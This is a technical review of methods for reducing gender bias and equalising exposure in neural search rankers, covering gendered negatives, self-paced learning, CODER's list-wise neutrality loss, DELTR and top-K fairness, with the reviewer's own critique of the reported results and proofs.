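| BERT-Tiny | Gendered negatives | 0.150 | 0.975 | 0.010 |

As in the comparison with the bias-aware loss, these AdvBert versions are probably among its most neutral. That matters less in this comparison, because training with gendered negatives produced more neutral results than AdvBert and reduced relevance less. Both retrained rankers scored higher on neutrality than a random order (0.948), presumably because they had learned to avoid gendered text and not just to ignore it.

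MRR may understate how much relevance drops. Each query has about one passage marked relevant, and the results page has ten places, so a ranker can fill the other nine with neutral but unhelpful text without lowering its MRR.

Seyedsalehi later repeated the method with MiniLM and two negatives per query, with even better results. NFaiRR rose from 0.81 to 0.96 on the sensitive queries and from 0.71 to 0.88 on the gender-neutral ones, and MRR didn't fall on either set. Combining the method with a ranker that keeps gender in a separate part of its vector raised NFaiRR further, to 0.98 and 0.92, but cut MRR by about a tenth relative to the untreated ranker.

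Neither study reports how gendered negatives affect queries about men or women. For "earliest pregnancy symptoms", the most gendered candidates not marked as relevant probably include good answers, and the method uses those as wrong answers. Large losses on such queries could barely change the average score on the development queries. In a larger set of 51,827 development queries, a classifier labelled only 7% as male or female. If the standard set has the same share, and if its gendered queries score about as well as the rest, a 40% loss on them alone would explain BERT-Base's entire 2.8% drop.

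### Stereotypes in the labels

That classifier comes from an earlier study of the relevance labels. In 2021, Bigdeli and colleagues trained BERT to recognise whether a query is about men, women or neither, with 86% accuracy. They then used LIWC to score the passages that the editors had marked as relevant to 1,405 queries of each kind. Passages for female queries had more words for anxiety and sadness, while those for male queries had more for anger, achievement and power. The team concluded that stereotypes are prevalent in the labels and that rankers could learn them.

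The editors may not be responsible for these differences. Published examples of the female queries include "what is mammogram screening?", and the male ones include "how many rings does michael jordan has?". Whoever picks the passages, one on cancer screening will probably mention anxiety, and one on a basketball champion will probably mention achievement. To show that the labels add a stereotype, one would have to compare the marked passages with other good answers to the same query.

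Seyedsalehi's thesis comes closer to showing a mismatch within queries. In a sample of 10,000 gendered queries from MS MARCO, about 16% of male queries led to mostly female passages, while over 22% of female queries led to mostly male passages.

Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, tried to repair the labelled data. Despite the title, they left the existing labels alone and added new examples in four steps:

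1. A T5 language model, trained on MS MARCO's labelled pairs, wrote a query for each passage in the collection.
2. The classifier sorted these queries into 460,776 male, 298,389 female and about 8 million neutral ones. Each passage took the gender of its query.
3. LIWC described every passage by 22 numbers for emotions, thinking, drives and personal concerns.
4. Each query about one gender got a partner about the other, chosen so that the two passages had the most similar LIWC profiles.

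The training data might therefore include both a passage about an anxious woman and one about an equally anxious man. When the added pairs equaled 25% of the original training set, BERT-Base's MRR@10 on the development queries fell by 2.5%, from 0.308 to 0.300. At 35%, it fell by 5.7%, a significant drop, so the team used 25%.

For queries about men and women, the differences between the retrieved passages shrank modestly. The gap fell by 12% for personal concerns, 18% for words about thinking and 36% for emotions, though the emotion gap was by far the smallest to begin with. On the 1,765 gender-neutral queries, term-frequency ARaB fell from 0.072 to 0.059. With BERT-Tiny it fell from 0.076 to 0.047, compared with 0.064 for AdvBert, but MRR dropped by 9%. The study doesn't report NFaiRR.

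It is also unclear whether the matching helped. The original data contains more male queries than female ones, and the added pairs contain equal numbers of each. Adding equal numbers of randomly chosen male and female examples might have reduced the skew just as much, but the team didn't test this.

### Equal search quality for queries about men and women

Someone who asks "who played carol brady?" wants a passage about a woman, so a ranker that avoids gendered text serves them badly. For such queries, fairness means finding the right answer as often as for comparable queries about men. This goal is separate from returning neutral results, as was Li and colleagues' goal of closing the accuracy gap. A ranker can return neutral passages for the governor query and still often miss the right answer when people ask about women.

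Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers*, measured the difference on 1,405 male and 1,405 female test queries.

| Ranker | MRR@10, male queries | MRR@10, female queries | Male advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.278 | 0.228 | 22% |
| BERT-Tiny | 0.407 | 0.340 | 20% |
| MiniLM | 0.491 | 0.429 | 14% |

The researchers suspected that the labels caused the gap between male and female queries, because male queries share more words with their marked passages, which would make them easier to learn from. But BM25 doesn't learn from the labels, and it has the largest relative gap, so much of the difference must come from the test queries themselves. All five of the paper's sample male queries name a person ("how old is tom selleck?"), and a rare name makes the right passage easy to find. Two of the five female samples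 are about pregnancy and mammograms, where many passages use the same few words.

To balance the training data, they sorted queries into bins by their BM25 score with the marked passage. One version kept equal numbers of male and female queries in each bin and discarded the rest. The other kept every query and filled the gaps with queries that a language model wrote for existing passages.

Both versions reduced the gap significantly. The version with generated queries reduced it more and maintained or improved overall search quality, perhaps because it also provided more training data. With DistilRoBERTa, balancing made male and female queries perform alike and left the average unchanged. If that average covers equal numbers of both, the female queries gained only what the male queries lost. Equal scores alone therefore don't show that search improved for women, so each group's score needs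 to be checked separately.

### Easy examples first

All the designs so far need a word list or a classifier to detect gender. *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias*, which Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues published at the WSDM conference in 2026, needs neither. It assumes that biased examples are harder to learn and so have a higher loss. It uses self-paced learning to give these examples less weight early in training and full weight by the end.

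Each example consists of a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. At training step $t$, the method rescales the losses in the current batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. An example with rescaled loss $\hat\ell$ gets the weight

$$w_t=1-\lambda_t\,\hat\ell,\qquad \lambda_t=\lambda_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. Take a batch with losses of 0, 0.5 and 2, which become 0, 0.25 and 1. If $\lambda_0$ is 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.2 at the start, 1, 0.9 and 0.6 halfway through, and 1 for all three at the end.

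The experiments used 3 million examples in a single pass. A hard example that comes up early therefore gets a low weight instead of being saved for later in training, although other examples with the same query may come later.

### The proof about the gender loss gap

Le and colleagues also offer a proof that their weighting makes training fairer. They define the gender loss gap $G$ as the average loss on examples whose relevant passage is female, minus the average loss on those whose relevant passage is male. According to their theorem, $|G|$ never grows from one training step to the next.

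The proof approximates the effect of one step by a straight line, so that the change in $G$ is minus the step size times the inner product of two gradients, that of $G$ and that of the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}$. A lemma gives this product as

$$\langle\nabla G,\nabla\mathcal{L}\rangle=\lambda_t\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(s,\;\hat\ell\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2\bigr)$$

where $s$ is +1 for female examples and −1 for male ones. If female examples have the higher losses, the covariance is positive and the step lowers $G$.

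This needs several extra assumptions, although the paper says it needs none. Steps must be small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, every batch must have a gap in the same direction as the full data, and examples with higher losses must have larger gradients. The lemma also has a more basic problem, which can be shown with just two examples.

Suppose a female example has a loss of 2 and a male example has a loss of 1, each gradient has length 1, and changing one score doesn't affect the other. If $\lambda_t$ is 0.8, the female example gets a weight of 0.2 and the male example a weight of 1. A step that would lower both losses by 0.1 under equal weights now lowers them by 0.02 and 0.1, so the gap between the losses grows from 1 to 1.08. The lemma gives an inner product of +0.4, but the correct value is −0.4.

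The theorem is therefore false as stated. Giving less weight to the group that is harder to rank slows improvement on that group. The gap may still shrink in a real network because examples share parameters, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

Even if the proof were correct, it would establish little about whether the results are neutral. The paper treats ARaB, NFaiRR and LIWC as if they rose and fell with the gap in loss between the two groups. But these metrics count gendered words in the results, and equal losses don't limit how many of those words appear.

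### Whether a high loss indicates bias

The paper's main evidence for its premise is that queries about women share fewer words with their marked passages. This makes the queries harder without making them biased. If they do have higher losses, the method trains less on them, even though search already works less well for women. The experiments didn't include queries about women.

There is similar evidence from image recognition. Pan, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated people's ages from photographs in *Self-Paced Deep Regression Forests with Consideration of Ranking Fairness* and found that self-paced learning can make bias worse. Age groups with few photographs have large errors, so training leaves them until late. They instead started training with both easy and underrepresented examples.

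In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found that networks learn a harmful bias first, because it is easier than the real task. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour predicted the digit in 99.5% of the training images. The loss soon fell to near zero on images that followed the pattern and stayed high on the exceptions. Giving the exceptions more weight, where self-paced learning would have given them less, raised accuracy on images without the pattern from 35% to 63%.

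The same can happen in a ranker that has learned to prefer passages with "he". If the passage marked relevant for the governor query is neutral and the irrelevant one contains "he", the ranker gets the order wrong and the loss is high. The self-paced method then reduces the weight of this example, even though it could correct the preference. If the relevant passage contains "he" and the other is neutral, the loss is low and the example keeps almost its full weight.

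An example can also have a high loss simply because it is hard. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) describes a method for image classifiers that looks for examples conflicting with a bias. The method tended to pick out examples that were merely hard when the training data was unbiased. On biased data, keeping easy and hard examples in balance throughout training worked better than starting with either kind.

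For rankers, the closest test is a comparison with *Bias-Aware Curriculum Sampling For Fair Ranking* (2025), by Seyedsalehi, Le and colleagues. Their method also changes which examples the ranker learns from early in training, but sorts them by the gendered words in the relevant passage instead of by loss. Both papers compare their method with gendered negatives. The table shows scores for the top ten results on the 215 and the 1,765 queries.

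| Training | MRR | NFaiRR | Term-frequency ARaB | LIWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered negatives | 0.182 / 0.256 | 0.909 / 0.820 | 0.094 / 0.076 | 0.56 / 1.15 |
| Least gendered examples first | 0.199 / 0.267 | 0.913 / 0.838 | 0.038 / 0.006 | 0.51 / 1.03 |
| Lowest loss first | 0.208 / 0.288 | 0.880 / 0.779 | 0.008 / 0.072 | 0.67 / 1.33 |

Le and colleagues write that their method reduces bias more than gendered negatives do. That holds for ARaB on the sensitive queries. On the gender-neutral queries, the ARaB results are mixed for the top ten, and gendered negatives do better for the top twenty. Gendered negatives also do better on NFaiRR and LIWC for both query sets. Sorting by gendered words gave more neutral results than sorting by loss, while sorting by loss gave the highest MRR. One would expect this if loss mostly reflects difficulty or faulty labels, so that playing down high-loss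 examples mainly improves relevance.

The self-paced ranker's neutrality is also not unusual. The untreated pointwise BERT-Mini ranker from the loss experiments was slightly more neutral, with NFaiRR scores of 0.89 and 0.79 on the same two sets.

The two papers can be compared only roughly. One reports using a four-layer BERT and the other what appears to be a two-layer one, yet their shared baselines have the same scores to four decimal places, so at least one paper probably compares networks of different sizes. Both also report that CODER's MRR on the sensitive queries falls from 0.0014 for the top ten to 0.0001 for the top twenty, which is impossible because a longer list can only add relevant passages.

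The 2025 study also found that starting with the least gendered examples gave the best balance of fairness and relevance. Starting with the most gendered ones still produced fairer results than a random order, although MRR fell by up to 7%. If early exposure to gendered text were the cause of a ranker's bias, starting with the most gendered examples should have made the results less fair.

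## A list-wise loss that favours neutral documents

The bias-aware losses compare two passages at a time, but the neutrality of a results page depends on all ten passages it shows. In *Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization* (2022), Zerveas, Rekabsaz and colleagues proposed a loss that covers the whole list. Their ranker scores 1,000 candidates for a query together. One term of the loss rewards high scores for relevant passages, and the other penalises gendered passages in the top ten. Zerveas describes the method and its results in a thesis chapter with the same title.

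### Training only the query encoder

The method extends CODER (contextual document embedding reranking), which fine-tunes a trained dual encoder. The dual encoder here was TAS-B, which is based on DistilBERT and had already been trained for search on MS MARCO. Its passage encoder computes all the passage vectors once, and fine-tuning then changes only the query encoder.

Training on long lists therefore takes little computation. Each query needs one pass through the network and 1,000 dot products, while a cross-encoder would need 1,000 passes. Zerveas and colleagues trained CODER for relevance alone in 3.5 hours on a single graphics card. The candidates for each query are the passages marked relevant and BM25's top results. Random passages would be a poor choice because they almost never reach the top ten, where neutrality matters.

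Because the passage vectors are fixed, training can reduce bias only by moving the query vector away from gendered text. Suppose two equally relevant passages have the vectors (3, 0) and (3, 1), where the second number indicates gendered wording. (In real vectors, no single number isolates gendered wording.) A query vector of (1, 0.5) gives them scores of 3 and 3.5, so the gendered passage ranks first. If training changes the query vector to (1, −0.5), the scores become 3 and 2.5, and the neutral passage ranks first.

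A search engine could therefore keep two query encoders, one ordinary and one trained for neutrality, and use both with the same stored passage vectors. As with the removable modules, an operator could then use the neutral encoder only for queries that need neutral results.

### The two terms

If $y$ stands for the relevance labels, $s$ for the ranker's scores and $\omega$ for the passages' neutrality, the loss is

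$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\sigma(y)_i\log\frac{\sigma(y)_i}{\sigma(s)_i}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sigma(s)_i\log\frac{\sigma(s)_i}{\sigma(\omega)_i}$$

The first term is the ListNet loss, where $\sigma$ again turns numbers into probabilities, and the second covers only the top ten. Both are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The order of the sets matters because a KL divergence weights each difference by the first set. The relevance term is weighted by the labels, and the neutrality term by the ranker's own probabilities.

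Zerveas chose the order of the relevance term so that it mainly penalises low scores for marked passages rather than high scores for unmarked ones, many of which may be good answers. This protects unmarked answers only weakly, because the probabilities add up to 1 and raising the marked passage's probability lowers the others. If an unmarked passage has a probability of 0.67, the loss pushes its score down by 0.67, however good the answer is. A stronger reason for this order is that the reverse would make the loss infinite whenever the ranker gave an unmarked passage any probability, since unmarked passages have a target probability of 0.

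The neutrality objective is to penalise high scores for gendered passages without promoting passages just because they are neutral. Weighting passages by the ranker's own probabilities does this, because a passage with a very low score has little effect on the loss.

The three governor passages show how the terms interact. As before, they score 2, 1 and 0, and the editor marked the second, which contains "he" and "his". Their neutralities are 1, 0 and 1. These three passages make up the entire list, to keep the example small.

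| Passage | Ranker's probability | Neutrality target | Push from relevance | Push from neutrality ($\lambda$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no gendered words | 0.67 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −0.12 |
| Second: "he" and "his", marked relevant | 0.24 | 0.16 | +0.76 | −0.04 |
| Third: no gendered words | 0.09 | 0.42 | −0.09 | +0.16 |

The relevance term is 1.41 and the neutrality term is 0.27. Reversing the order of the neutrality term would increase the upward push on the third passage from 0.16 to 0.33. The difference is much larger for a passage that the ranker scores very low. If the third passage scored −5, the reversed term would still push it up by 0.42, but the actual term would push it up by only 0.005.

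If training could set the three scores freely, the ranking would depend on the fairness weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the marked passage has a probability of 0.54 and the other two have 0.23 each, so the marked passage ranks first despite its gendered wording. At $\lambda = 3$, all three tie. At $\lambda = 5$, the marked passage has 0.28 and the neutral ones have 0.36 each, so the marked passage ranks last. If the editor had instead marked the first passage, which is neutral, it would rank first at any weight.

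### Neutral pages are penalised too

The neutrality term pushes the first passage down by more than it pushes the gendered one, although the first contains no gendered words. The reason becomes clear when we rewrite the term, with the probabilities $p=\sigma(s)$ taken over the top ten:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neutral}}=\log\sum_i e^{\omega_i}\;-\;\sum_i p_i\,\omega_i\;-\;H(p)$$

The first part depends only on which passages are in the list. The second is their average neutrality, weighted by the ranker's probabilities. The third, $H(p)$, is the entropy, which is highest when the ranker gives every passage the same probability. Training therefore lowers the loss both by favouring neutral passages and by making the scores more equal.

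For a page of ten neutral passages, the neutrality term is 0 only if all ten have the same score. Suppose one of them is marked relevant and the other 990 candidates have negligible probabilities. Without the neutrality term, training would push the relevant passage's probability towards 1. With a fairness weight of 1, the combined loss is lowest when that probability is 0.48. With a weight of 20, it is lowest at 0.14, with the other nine passages at about 0.10 each. The relevant passage still ranks first, but a small scoring error on a new query could change that. Some of the relevance lost at high weights may therefore come from flatter scores rather than from removing gendered text.

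Multiplying the neutralities by a constant such as 5 before turning them into probabilities would reduce this side effect. In the published version, the target for a fully neutral passage is only 2.7 times the target for a fully one-sided passage.

Any score between 0 and 1 can replace gender neutrality in the term. Zerveas suggests political neutrality. Passages with words such as "wokeness" or "neoliberal" would then rank lower for a question about whether inflation is higher than in the 1970s. The experiments cover only gender. A political word list would also penalise a passage that explains what those words mean.

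### Against adversarial training

Zerveas and colleagues compared their ranker with AdvBert, which is trained to keep a second network from detecting gender. They also built AdvTAS-B, which applies the same adversarial method to the TAS-B dual encoder. Its gender classifier takes the query and passage vectors side by side as input. Training changes both encoders, so using AdvTAS-B for retrieval would mean recomputing all 8.8 million passage vectors.

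They trained each method with a range of fairness weights and tested it on the 215 sensitive queries. For each method, they took the four results with the best balance of MRR and NFaiRR among those with an NFaiRR between 0.90 and 0.93. The table gives the averages.

| Ranker | Starting network | NFaiRR | MRR@10 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODER with neutrality loss | TAS-B | 0.915 | 0.222 | 0.429 |
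| AdvTAS-B | TAS-B | 0.911 | 0.217 | 0.381 |
| AdvBert | BERT-Mini | 0.919 | 0.193 | 0.402 |

CODER's MRR is 0.029 higher than AdvBert's, but AdvTAS-B's is already 0.024 higher without any list-wise loss. About five-sixths of CODER's advantage therefore comes from starting with TAS-B, which is larger than BERT-Mini and already trained for search. The remaining 0.005 is too small to be strong evidence of a difference on 215 queries.

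On recall, however, CODER ranked the marked passage in the top ten for about ten more queries than AdvTAS-B, which did worse than AdvBert. The list-wise method may therefore help more with getting the marked passage into the top ten than with ranking it first.

The chosen range of NFaiRR also favours CODER. Masoudian and colleagues later used the same loss, and their ranker had an NFaiRR of 0.904 before any neutrality training. If Zerveas's ranker started from a similar level, the table shows CODER after very little debiasing. AdvBert's four-layer network started from about 0.854, so its NFaiRR had to rise much more to reach the same range.

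Choosing the four best results probably helps the adversarial methods, though. Their scores vary widely between settings, so the best four include some that are high by luck, and an engineer who trains a single ranker can't count on matching them.

### Control over the trade-off

CODER's reliability is a stronger argument for it than the averages. Zerveas reports that its relevance and neutrality changed smoothly during training and levelled off, so an engineer can see when to stop. Raising the fairness weight increased neutrality and lowered relevance in a nearly linear trade-off. Both adversarial rankers' scores kept fluctuating during training, and raising the fairness weight didn't reliably make them fairer. AdvTAS-B and CODER started from the same encoder, so the choice of network doesn't explain the difference between them. But they differ in both fairness method and relevance loss,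 so an adversary combined with the list-wise relevance loss might also be more stable than AdvTAS-B.

CODER also reached higher levels of neutrality. Adversarial training can't take NFaiRR much beyond that of a random order, about 0.948, but the neutrality loss actively favours neutral passages and can go further. With this loss, Masoudian and colleagues reached 0.972, at a high cost in relevance:

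| Fairness weight | NFaiRR | MRR@10 | MRR lost per extra 0.01 of NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.234 | – |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.183 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 0.142 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 0.972 | 0.079 | 0.037 |

The standard deviation of MRR between training runs was at most 0.003, which supports the claim of stability. However, the trade-off here gets steeper beyond an NFaiRR of about 0.94, where each further gain reduces relevance by more than twice as much as before.

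On the 30 TREC queries, which have little bias to remove, relevance fell less. Zerveas reports an NFaiRR of 0.967 and a perfect MRR of 1 with a fairness weight of 1, and an NFaiRR of 0.985 and an MRR of 0.944 with a weight of 8. MRR is a lenient measure here because most of these queries have many relevant passages.

Heuss, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking*, used CODER and AdvBert as baselines for a technique that reorders results after training. They too found CODER's trade-off predictable and AdvBert's highly unpredictable. CODER had an NDCG@10 of 0.25 at an NFaiRR of 0.920, and 0.24 at 0.927. AdvBert had 0.21 at 0.91, down from 0.26 without adversarial training. The researchers note that CODER needs a new training run for every fairness weight, which makes it harder to adjust than a method that works on finished rankings.

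Zerveas allowed 10 hours of training for each CODER run, 12 hours for AdvTAS-B and 8 days for AdvBert. Zerveas chose these limits after a few trial runs, and they don't measure how long each method needs. We can also learn little about the list-wise loss from them, because AdvTAS-B's limit was only slightly longer than CODER's. AdvBert was slow because it is a cross-encoder and started from a general language network that hadn't yet learned to search. CODER usually did best at or near the end of its 10 hours, so longer runs might have improved it.

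### A later study finds a large loss of relevance

Seyedsalehi and colleagues report in their 2025 work on pairwise penalties that CODER strongly reduced bias but markedly lowered MRR, which they say limits its practical use.

Both findings could be right if the studies used different fairness weights. Based on Masoudian and colleagues' results, weights of 5, 10 and 20 lower CODER's MRR by 22%, 39% and 66%. Seyedsalehi and colleagues say they used the best published configuration of each baseline. But Zerveas presents CODER as a range of trade-offs, so "best" could mean any configuration from one with little fairness adjustment to the most neutral one.

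The choice of baseline matters just as much. Compared with the 2025 study's untreated BERT-Mini ranker, which had an MRR of 0.18, CODER's MRR would be 2% higher with a weight of 5, 21% lower with a weight of 10 and 56% lower with a weight of 20. Percentage changes also don't show how well each method does in the end. On the 215 queries, the pairwise ranker with penalties on relevant passages reached an MRR of 0.20 and an NFaiRR of 0.88. Masoudian and colleagues' ranker was better on both before any neutrality training, although NFaiRR is only roughly comparable between papers.

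Results also depend on which parts of the network are trained. At nearly the same NFaiRR, the adjustable gates that Masoudian and colleagues built had more than twice the MRR of a fully retrained network, while ordinary adapters had an MRR of only 0.023. This loss function therefore doesn't have to cause a large drop in relevance.

The published code, *Improving Dense Retrieval by Training through Contextual Reranking*, trains CODER both with and without the neutrality loss. A replication should therefore report the fairness weight and the scores of the ranker trained without that loss.

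The evidence for CODER also has a weakness, because the studies that support it share authors with the original paper. Rekabsaz also worked on the gates, and Cohen and Eickhoff worked on the reordering study. The only comparison by a separate group found a large loss.

### Whether a list-wise loss can use bias penalties

Seyedsalehi and colleagues left a list-wise version of their own penalties for future work. They argue that the adjustments for biased and fair passages could cancel out within a list, and that each passage appears only once per query, so the ranker couldn't learn which ones are biased.

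The ListNet formula doesn't support this, because it pushes each passage's score separately. If the governor passages again score 2, 1 and 0, but the editor marked the first, the loss pushes the "he" passage down by 0.24. Adding a bias penalty of 1 to that passage during training raises its score in the loss from 1 to 2, and the push grows to 0.47. Penalties cancel only if every passage in the list has the same one, and then there is no difference in bias to correct.

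## Losses that equalise exposure between groups

When a search returns people, or products from different sellers, fairness depends on how much exposure each group receives. Losses that favour neutral text do not help with this, and researchers have built others that equalise exposure.

### Rules for dividing exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define a group's exposure as the average exposure of its members:

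$$E(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\mathrm{rank}(i))}$$

Their simplest criterion, equal exposure, requires this average to be the same for both groups. Another makes exposure proportional to merit. If $U(G)$ is a group's average relevance, it requires

$$\frac{E(G_0)}{U(G_0)}=\frac{E(G_1)}{U(G_1)}$$

They also describe a version for expected clicks, which they model as exposure times relevance.

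Their main example is a search for a software engineer that returns six applicants. The three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts the men first. They receive exposures of 1, 0.63 and 0.50, and the women 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36, so the group averages are 0.71 and 0.39. A difference of 0.03 in average relevance has cost the women 45% of the exposure that the men get. (The paper's text says 30%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

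Equal exposure would give each group an average of 0.55. Exposure in proportion to merit would give the men 0.56 and the women 0.54. No single ranking of six people achieves either, because the group with the top place always averages at least 0.58. Singh and Joachims therefore show different rankings to different users, so that the averages match the chosen target over many searches.

In this example, equal exposure lowers DCG, the unnormalised form of NDCG, by only 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. But the criterion ignores relevance, so if the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would produce the same mixture of orders and lower DCG by about a fifth. The merit criterion would be impossible to meet in that case, because even putting all the men first gives them only 1.8 times the women's exposure, while their relevance would be about 40 times as high.

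The choice between the two criteria depends on how much one trusts the relevance scores. According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, equal exposure assumes that measured merit differs from true merit. The merit criterion treats the measurements as accurate. Singh and Joachims note that the women's small disadvantage in their example might exist only because 3% of employers are biased. In that case, the merit criterion would pass on the bias, though much more weakly than sorting does.

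### DELTR and the top-one probability

Exposure is hard to train on because it depends on the sorted order of the scores. If the fourth-ranked applicant's score rises from 0.770 to 0.779, her exposure stays at 0.43. At 0.781 she overtakes the man above her, and her exposure jumps to 0.50. Training relies on measuring how tiny changes in the scores affect the loss, and here they nearly always have no effect. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main challenge in optimising any ranking measure based on sorting.

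Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, avoid the problem with a smooth substitute. Their method, DELTR, extends the list-wise loss ListNet and reuses the probabilities $P_i$ that ListNet computes from the scores. Each $P_i$ is the item's chance of being ranked first, and DELTR treats this top-one probability as the item's exposure, up to a constant factor. If $\bar P_0$ and $\bar P_1$ are the averages for the non-protected and the protected group, the loss is

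$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;\bar P_0-\bar P_1\bigr)^2$$

DELTR applies the penalty only when the protected group's average exposure is lower than the other group's. Otherwise, it trains for relevance alone.

Top-one probability can differ greatly from the exposure people actually receive. If the six applicants' scores equal their relevances, the women's average top-one probability is only 3% below the men's, but their exposure in the sorted list is 45% lower. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the order unchanged but widens the gap in top-one probability from 3% to 26%. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the scores, without changing the ranking. The relevance term limits this but doesn't rule it out.

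The penalty is also tiny. In a list of 1,000 people, the average top-one probability is 0.001, so the squared gap is usually around a millionth or less. The experiments therefore use fairness weights from 3,000 to 50 million.

DELTR as tested is not a neural ranker. It scores each person with a weighted sum of features, one of which is the protected attribute. Zehlike and colleagues compared it with two ordinary ListNet rankers, one that used the protected attribute and one that didn't, on three datasets:

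- **Expert search.** The task is to find experts on 60 topics among 1,092 people who wrote to the mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium. The researchers added a bias to the training lists by placing male experts above female experts and male non-experts above female ones.
- **Engineering students.** The ranker sorts about 675 students a year by their expected first-year grades, using school grades and admission tests.
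- **Law students.** The task is the same for a sample of about 2,200 US law students.

| Task and protected group | Ranker with the attribute | Ranker without it | DELTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: women | All women at the bottom | Best relevance, almost equal exposure | Close to the ranker without it at a large weight |
| Engineering: women | High relevance, low exposure | Slightly less relevance, much more exposure | Near-equal exposure at a large weight, with less relevance |
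| Engineering: public-school students | Among the best on both | Among the worst on both | Same as the ranker with it |
| Law: women | Marginally higher relevance, much less exposure | Slightly less relevance | About the same relevance as the ranker without it at a large weight |
| Law: Black students | All Black students at the bottom | Best relevance | More exposure, at a cost in relevance |

The ordinary ranker placed Black law students last, even those with good grades and test scores. It had learned a large weight on race from a small average difference between groups.

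Leaving out the attribute solved this problem but created another for public-school students, who tended to get better university grades than private-school students with the same test scores. A ranker that ignored the type of school therefore underrated them. DELTR did reasonably well in both situations, which helps a designer who doesn't know which one applies.

Zehlike and colleagues also conclude that fairness can increase relevance. Their clearest case is the expert search, where they had put the bias into the training data themselves, and leaving out gender worked better than DELTR. The result shows that a fairness penalty can undo an irrelevant bias in the training order, but not how often real training data is biased in this way.

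They also compared DELTR with FA\*IR, which moves people up the list until the protected group has a minimum share of every top section. When they applied FA\*IR to the training lists, a low target share often changed nothing, and a high one made the ranker favour people for belonging to the protected group. When they applied it to finished rankings, it generally lost more relevance than DELTR for the same exposure.

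### Counting only the top K

An average over the whole list can hide a gap where it matters. If a company interviews ten applicants, being eleventh is no better than being two-hundredth. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, therefore count only the exposure of items in the top $K$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{K}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{|G_0|}\sum_{i\in G_0}T_i\,P_i-\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{i\in G_1}T_i\,P_i\right]^2$$

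$T_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is in the top $K$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_i$ is again the top-one probability. This penalty applies whichever group is ahead, unlike DELTR's.

$T_i$ jumps between 0 and 1, which brings back the problem of sorting. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth function of the difference between the item's score and a threshold $t$, the score of the item in place $K+1$. To find the threshold without sorting, they minimise an expression equivalent to

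$$(K+\varepsilon)\,t+\sum_i\max(0,\;s_i-t)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Take the six applicants with $K=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. While $t$ is below 0.78, at least three scores exceed it, so raising $t$ shrinks the sum faster than it increases the first term. Above 0.78, at most two scores exceed $t$, and the total rises. The minimum is at 0.78, and the two applicants above it are the top two.

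The thresholds depend on the scores, which change as the network learns, so training has to solve one minimisation inside another. At each step, the algorithm draws a random sample of queries and items, moves the thresholds a little towards the values that solve the inner minimisation, and updates the network. Running averages reduce the noise in the estimates from these small samples.

A theorem guarantees that the algorithm reaches a point where the smoothed loss is almost flat, though not necessarily the best such point. In practice, Zhang and colleagues drop the part of the gradient that comes from $T_i$, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they use. Dropping it also removes the direct signal for moving an item into the top $K$.

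They tested the method with a neural network that recommends films from the MovieLens and Netflix datasets. The two groups were either horror films and other films, documentaries and other films, or films from before and after 1990. For each user, the network ranked five films the user had rated and 300 the user hadn't. The table shows NDCG and, after the slash, the exposure gap in the top $K$; a smaller gap is fairer. All fairness penalties have a weight of 100,000.

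| Training | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.577 / 0.0139 | 0.591 / 0.0069 | 0.597 / 0.0034 |
| DELTR | 0.545 / 0.0114 | 0.566 / 0.0042 | 0.559 / 0.0008 |
| Same optimiser, whole-list gap | 0.574 / 0.0103 | 0.589 / 0.0063 | 0.595 / 0.0012 |
| Same optimiser, top-K gap | 0.572 / 0.0095 | 0.585 / 0.0042 | 0.590 / 0.0012 |

For the top 50, the new method cut the gap by 32% and NDCG by 1%. Restricting the penalty to the top $K$ explains only part of the smaller gap, since the whole-list penalty with the same optimiser cut it by 26%. For the top 200, the restriction made no difference to the gap, as expected, since 200 places are two-thirds of the list. DELTR had the smallest gap there, so the paper's claim that its method consistently outperforms the others doesn't hold at this fairness weight.

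Most of DELTR's shortfall in NDCG remains when its fairness penalty is switched off. In that setting, it scored 0.550 for the top 50, against 0.577 for the network without a fairness penalty. DELTR uses ListNet as its relevance loss, while the other network uses a smooth approximation of NDCG.

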